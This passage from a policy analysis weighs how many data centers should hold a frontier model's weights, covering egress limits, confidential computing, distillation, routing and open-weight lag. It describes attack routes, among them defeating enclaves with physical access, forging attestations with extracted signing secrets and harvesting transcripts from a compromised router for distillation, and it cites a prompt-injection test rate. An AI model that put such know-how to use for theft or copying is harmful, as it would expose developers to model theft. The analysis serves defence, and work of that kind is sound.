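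If the loss were 7%, a developer with 1,000 replicas would need about 75 more. These would cost roughly $75 million, based on the earlier example of $1 billion for a thousand servers. Engineering work would add to this, especially for the key store and for supporting several kinds of chip. The total would still be small compared with the revenue a large developer could lose by giving up sites when computing is scarce.

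### What physical access can still do

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, sets a modest aim for confidential computing, which is to make reading protected data "not an economically or logically viable attack" for whoever runs the machine. This is harder to achieve the more the data is worth, and few files are worth more than a frontier model's weights.

In 2025 and 2026, academic researchers showed that people with physical access to a server and inexpensive equipment could defeat some of this hardware, including protected areas in recent Intel and AMD processors. In some cases the researchers could also extract the secrets used to sign attestations. Intel and AMD replied that they hadn't designed these features to withstand physical attacks. NVIDIA's protection normally works with an enclave on the main processor, so a weakness in the enclave can also affect models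 running on NVIDIA's accelerators.

These findings matter a great deal when deciding how many sites to use, because each added site gives more people physical access to a machine. RAND anticipated the problem in 2024, when it noted that the enclaves available on GPUs did not resist physical attack, as its SL4 requires them to.

A forged attestation could also turn an attack on one machine into a threat to every site. Someone who extracted the signing secret from a secondhand server might use it to pass off a fake enclave as genuine and obtain keys from the key store. The developer can guard against this by listing the individual chips installed at its sites and refusing keys to all others, but the list would not stop an attacker who extracted the secret from one of those chips.

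The protection still makes theft harder. An administrator who might otherwise be able to copy the weights from a desk has to open or alter a running server and collect the pieces of a model spread over several accelerators, without being noticed. Guards, cameras and seals on the racks work much better against physical tampering than against someone typing commands.

### Which risks remain at each site

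The table compares what each defense does against different thieves, assuming the developer holds the keys itself.

| Thief's method | Egress limit | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Break into one site's servers over the network | Slows the theft, possibly by months | Stops it unless the enclave or its program has a flaw |
| Use a cloud administrator's login | Slows it, unless the login can raise the cap | Stops ordinary copying |
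| Steal a disk from the building | No effect | Leaves the thief with an encrypted file |
| Attach equipment to a running server | No effect | Makes it harder, but researchers have defeated some hardware |
| Order the host company's staff to help | Little effect, since they control the network | Makes it harder, but they have all the physical access they need |
| Exploit a flaw in serving software at every site | Much weaker, because the caps add up | No effect if the flaw is in the program inside the enclave |
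| Take over the key store | Slows removal of the weights, but not of the key | No effect |

Neither defense stops an intruder from using the model where it is. Someone who controls a server may be able to send the model dangerous questions without the usual filters until the developer finds out. This is less serious than a permanent leak, because the developer can stop the misuse.

Under the earlier formula, forty sites with a 1% yearly risk each, plus a 5% shared risk, had a total risk of 36.4% without these defenses. If the two defenses cut the risk at each site to 0.1%, and the key store raises the shared risk to 6%, the total falls to 9.7%. Closing 37 sites without adding either defense gave 7.8%, so the developer could instead keep all forty with a total risk about two percentage points higher.

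That result requires the defenses to remove nine-tenths of the risk at each site. If half of the original risk comes from people who can open the machines, and the defenses do nothing about them, each site still carries at least a 0.5% risk and the total is about 23%. The 1% and the split are both guesses, but they suggest that a developer that wants to keep many sites should spend its money on controlling who can touch the servers once it has encrypted the weights.

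Egress limits and encrypted weights may well be a cheaper alternative to closing sites if the attackers are criminals working over the network or technicians with no special equipment. They offer poor protection, at least with current hardware, against a state that can put a trained person in the server room. The developer would still have to guard every building that held its best model, and a few of the forty might be in places where it couldn't.

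## Serving only smaller models widely

A developer that can't guard all forty of its buildings well could still serve from them by running a smaller model there and keeping its best one at three secure sites. Most users would have a capable model nearby, and requests that needed the best model would go to the secure sites.

On the earlier figures, with a 1% yearly risk at each site and a 5% shared risk, the large model would have a 7.8% chance of being stolen each year and the small one 36.4%. Over three years, the small model's chance would rise to about 74%. The developer should therefore widely serve only a model whose theft it could tolerate, and that model also has to be good enough to sell.

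### How a small model learns from a large one

Developers can train a small model on ordinary text, but they often get better results by training it to imitate a large one. This is called distillation, with the large model as the teacher and the small one as the student. If the training text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", ordinary training rewards the student only for predicting "Canberra". A teacher might assign a probability of 90% to Canberra, 6% to Sydney and 2% to Melbourne, so a student trained to match it also learns that Sydney is a plausible mistake and "banana" is not.

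The standard loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, goes back to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google. It combines the correct answer with the teacher's probabilities:

$$\text{loss} = \alpha\,\bigl(-\log p(y)\bigr) + (1-\alpha)\,\tau^2 \sum_i q_\tau(i)\,\log\frac{q_\tau(i)}{p_\tau(i)}.$$

Here *y* is the correct token, *p* the student's probabilities and *q* the teacher's. The first term is large when the student gives the correct token a low probability. The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary and is zero when student and teacher agree exactly. The developer chooses α to set the balance between the two terms. A temperature τ above 1 flattens both sets of probabilities, so differences among unlikely tokens count for more. The factor τ² keeps the second term from losing influence as the temperature rises.

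A simpler method is to train the student on answers written by the teacher, as ordinary text. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. It trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of which R1 had written. With a twentieth of R1's parameters, the 32-billion-parameter student scored roughly nine-tenths as high, with 72.6% to R1's 79.8% on a mathematics competition and 62.1% to 71.5% on graduate-level science questions. When DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter base by trial and error instead, it reached only 47% on the mathematics. But the smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 33.8% on the science questions, little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four choices.

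These tests consist of short, self-contained problems, and small models fall further behind larger ones on long problems. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2026, is a recent example. Its training data includes text that other models generated, so some of its skill may be distilled. According to *Claude Haiku 5.5 is here* (Gangwar, 2026), it approaches the larger Sonnet 5.5 on the benchmarks Anthropic shared. But Anthropic (2026) reports in its Transparency Hub that Haiku 5.5 struggled with longer, open-ended research tasks. It was also easier to trick than Claude Opus 5.5. In a test where attackers hid instructions in material the model read, they succeeded within 15 attempts 7.1% of the time, compared with 1.0% for Opus 5.5.

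### Compressed copies and imitations by outsiders

Compression also makes a model smaller, but the result is still the same model. Cloudflare stored the weights of GLM 5.2 in 4 bits each instead of 8, which cut the file from 705 to 421 gigabytes and changed the model's benchmark scores by less than a point. Such a copy would be useful to a thief as well as to an operator, so a developer that put compressed copies of its best model at forty sites would still risk having that model stolen from any of them.

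Outsiders can also distill a model without its developer's consent. They send it thousands of questions through the normal service and train their own model on the answers. They see only the text, not the teacher's probabilities, but DeepSeek's students show that training on text alone can produce a capable model. Keeping the weights at three sites instead of forty doesn't prevent this, because the service sends out the same answers either way.

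Developers have to defend against this copying in the service itself. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it had found large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities, and that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer any request that looked like part of such an attempt. According to rud.is's account of Anthropic's August risk report, the company counts an attack as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 transcripts and makes the imitator noticeably better at coding, hacking or biology. Fable 5 therefore shows users only a summary of its reasoning, and a small model rewrites Fable 5's remarks between steps.

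Anthropic tested these defenses by training other models on real transcripts. Those models gained clearly less in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. The company called the defenses "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately trying to get around them. So an outsider may be able to copy some of the abilities a thief would want from the large model without entering a data center, although the imitation would be worse than the original.

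### Who may use a model and where its weights are

A developer can restrict a dangerous model by limiting who can use it or where it runs. Anthropic's 2026 models show that these two choices are largely independent.

| Model | Who can use it | Safeguards | Where Anthropic offers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anyone | Baseline (ASL-2) | Directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft |
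| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anyone | ASL-3 | Directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anyone | Same filters on weapons requests as Opus 5 | Directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | Broad filters | Directly and through other companies |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Approved organizations | Some filters lifted | Restricted programs |
| Model 2 | Anthropic only | Internal | Nowhere outside Anthropic |

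In February, Anthropic required ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4.6 but not for Haiku 4.5, yet it sold both through the same four channels. It might have run Opus in fewer data centers, but nothing it has published suggests a rule requiring this. Martin and Dogar found that Amazon offered Opus 4.1 in far fewer regions than smaller models, but a shortage of large machines would explain that as well as a security rule would.

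Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, so the stricter access rules for Mythos 5 don't reduce the number of machines that hold them. Anthropic (2026) calls the pair "two configurations" of one model, and it kept this arrangement for their successors, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1.

Model 2 comes closest to the proposal, since it doesn't have to handle customer requests. thezvi describes it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* confirms that the company has no plans to release it. thezvi suggests that it may be too specialized to sell, too dangerous, or too useful to competitors. Only the danger would be a reason to keep a model's weights at fewer sites because of its capability.

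No frontier developer is known to have a public rule of keeping its most capable models at the fewest sites. RAND left distillation out of its 2024 security benchmarks because it had too little evidence. There is now plenty of evidence that small models can be good, but hardly any on whether serving them widely instead of large ones makes a developer safer.

### Whether a stolen small model would matter

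Small models keep getting better, so a thief who can steal only the small one may still get capabilities that were at the frontier not long ago. In October 2025, Anthropic promoted Haiku 4.5 by comparing it with Claude Sonnet 4, which it described as state of the art five months earlier (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*).

For still smaller models, Epoch AI found in 2025 that one top gaming GPU could run a model as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag may be longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

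Haiku 5.5's lag is harder to estimate. On four automated tests related to chemical and biological weapons, it did about as well as Claude Sonnet 5 or better, but worse than Opus 5. Sonnet 5 came out in June 2026, three months before Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 states that the model did not advance the company's frontier, so Haiku 5.5 must be more than three months behind the best models. Five to twelve months is a reasonable estimate of the lag for small models, though the newest may be closer to the frontier.

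The lag measures how far behind a stolen model would be, but not whether it would be dangerous. In 2025, Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 under its lighter ASL-2 standard. Now, a year later, it treats Haiku 5.5 as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic runs filters to block such requests, but a thief's copy wouldn't have them. If Anthropic had decided in 2025 to spread its Haiku models freely, it would now be spreading one that it recognizes as dangerous.

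Whether the theft would add to that danger depends on what the thief could have downloaded for free. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, are also close behind the frontier:

- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long open models take to reach scores that a closed model has already achieved. On December 3, 2026, the best one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.
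- Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from the length of task that models can complete. Closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long.

If small closed models are at least five months behind the frontier and open models are three to four and a half months behind, a thief would gain little by stealing a small closed model, because a better open one would already be free. If a new small closed model were instead only three months behind and open models were four, the thief would have a better model than the public for about a month.

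This is the best argument for the proposal, but it relies on average performance. An open model could match Haiku 5.5 at coding and still be much worse at biology, in which case the theft of Haiku 5.5 would matter for biological weapons. The developer would have to compare its small model with public ones in each dangerous field before deploying it widely. It could also leave the riskiest biology out of the small model's training data and route legitimate biologists' questions to the central model.

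A model's place in the product line is a poor guide to whether it is safe to serve widely. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is Anthropic's middle model, yet it scored 167.93 on the company's capability index, against 169.12 for Opus 5.5. thezvi estimates that 1.5 points on the index equals about a month of progress, so Sonnet 5.5 was less than a month behind. Putting Sonnet 5.5's weights at forty sites while guarding Opus 5.5's at three would protect very little in general ability, although Anthropic judged Sonnet 5.5 to be well below Opus 5.5 at developing new weapons.

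The ranking of models can also change within weeks. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5, which was released about six weeks after Fable 5 and is cheaper to run, scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' index, compared with 60 for Fable 5. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 says that it is not more capable overall than Fable 5. A rule such as "Fable at three sites, Opus anywhere" would have needed a review soon after the developer adopted it.

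### How much secrecy open models leave

The lag of open models also weakens the case for guarding the large model. If a public model will match it in 93 days, stealing it gives a thief a head start of at most about three months. rud.is goes further and says that openly available models such as GLM 5.3 are as capable as Mythos 5. The measured lags suggest that this overstates the capability of open models, at least on average.

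Three months may still justify considerable protection. When a model can find flaws in widely used software, defenders can use those months to fix them before criminals have the same tool, and an early theft takes that time away. The lags also cover only released models, so someone who stole Model 2 would be further ahead of the public than someone who stole Fable 5.

The lag also depends on a few companies. Raschka puts the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the frontier, so the lead that secrecy protects would roughly double if the Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights. The developer could open more sites sooner if open models came closer to the frontier.

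### What customers pay for

A developer can't simply replace its best model with a small one at most of its sites if customers came for the best one. Few public figures show how use and revenue divide between model tiers, but prices give some idea of the revenue at stake. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists prices a hundredth as high, 10 cents and 50 cents, for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens.

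At that ratio, the large model can bring in most of the money while doing a small part of the work. If it produces a tenth of the tokens, its share of the revenue is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 100}{0.1 \times 100 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 92\%.$$

The large model would bring in half the revenue even if it handled only 1% of the tokens, so losing its customers would seriously hurt a developer. Under the proposal, customers could still use the large model from farther away, and the added delay would matter mainly for voice and other uses that need a very fast response. Only customers who insist on processing in their own country would be limited to the small model.

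Some evidence suggests that many customers don't need the best model. thezvi mentions a relatively low adoption rate for Fable 5. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice what OpenAI's service for software developers had handled in March. This shows a large demand for cheaper alternatives to frontier closed models. It is weaker evidence of demand for small models, because open models like Kimi K3 are huge.

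Cheap models can also do more than they used to. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about five- to tenfold a year. The Haiku models fit that pattern. *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (Willison, 2026) notes that the new model costs a tenth as much per token as the version from a year before, though it splits the same text into about 1.25 times as many tokens. The new model is better, and for prompts under the limit, the same text costs about an eighth as much.

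Customers may respond by asking for help with harder tasks. Anthropic said that Fable 5's lead over its other models grew with the length and complexity of the task. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude 4.5 Haiku* gives Fable 5.1 a score of 53 and Haiku 4.5 a score of 17, at a cost per task of at least $2.37 and $0.21 respectively. The models are almost a year apart, so some of that gap is due to age. Many people are evidently willing to pay eleven times as much for a task that the cheaper model would get wrong.

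### Sending hard requests to the center

Routing chooses between the two models for the user. A program at the local site estimates how hard a request is, answers the easy ones with the small model and passes the others to the large one. It can decide from the prompt alone, which is fast, or let the small model try first and check the answer. Checking the answer gives the program more information, but a user with a hard question then waits for both models. It also depends on spotting the small model's mistakes, which is often difficult.

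Anthropic already routes requests between models, though for different reasons. Because of the risk, Fable 5's filters send questions about hacking and most biology and chemistry, along with suspected distillation attempts, to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. Anthropic also suggests using Fable or Opus to plan a job and Haiku to do the simple parts.

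The share of work left at the center depends on how long the hard answers are as well as how many there are. If a fraction *h* of requests go to the center, and their answers are *r* times as long as the others, then

$$\text{center's share of tokens} = \frac{hr}{hr + (1-h)}.$$

| Requests sent to the center | Answers equally long | Four times as long | Ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 17% | 34% |
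| 20% | 20% | 50% | 71% |
| 40% | 40% | 73% | 87% |

The earlier service has 100 million daily users and a peak of 10 million tokens a second. If a fifth of its requests are hard and need answers four times as long as the others, a large model serving only the hard requests produces 5 million tokens a second at peak and needs 500 replicas instead of 1,000. If the small model runs ten times as fast on the same kind of server, it needs only 50 servers for the other requests. Putting two servers at each of the forty sites, so that one can fail, would take 80.

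But routers make mistakes. Suppose this one catches 90% of the hard requests and wrongly sends 10% of the easy ones to the center. The center then receives 26% of requests instead of 20%. It still produces half the tokens, because the extra easy answers balance the missing hard ones. But the small model answers the hard requests that the router misses, which are 2% of all requests, or 20 million a day. A user who gets a poor answer may ask again and insist on the large model, so the real saving would be somewhat smaller.

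Halving the work at the center would make it easier to keep the large model at only a few sites. By the earlier estimate, Anthropic's serving in 2026 needed up to about 1.7 gigawatts. If the large model now did all of that work and routing removed half, the remaining 0.83 gigawatts would fit in one campus the size of New Carlisle, not counting spare capacity. Anthropic's cheaper models already do some of the work, so the gain would be smaller. An agent that needs the large model at every step adds to the center's load, but one that uses it only to write a plan may leave nearly all the tokens to the local model.

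Routing also lets an intruder at a local site steal the center's answers, if they return through that site. If there are a billion requests a day and 26% go to the center, each of forty equal sites forwards about 75 a second. Someone who controls a site's router could then collect 10,000 answers in just over two minutes. That is as many transcripts as Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack requires, although the answers would also have to improve the imitating model.

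The center can avoid this by encrypting each answer so that only the user's device can read it. The local router would still see the questions, because it has to judge them. An intruder could also send questions in customers' names, so the center should limit how many it accepts from each site and check them as carefully as requests from the open internet.
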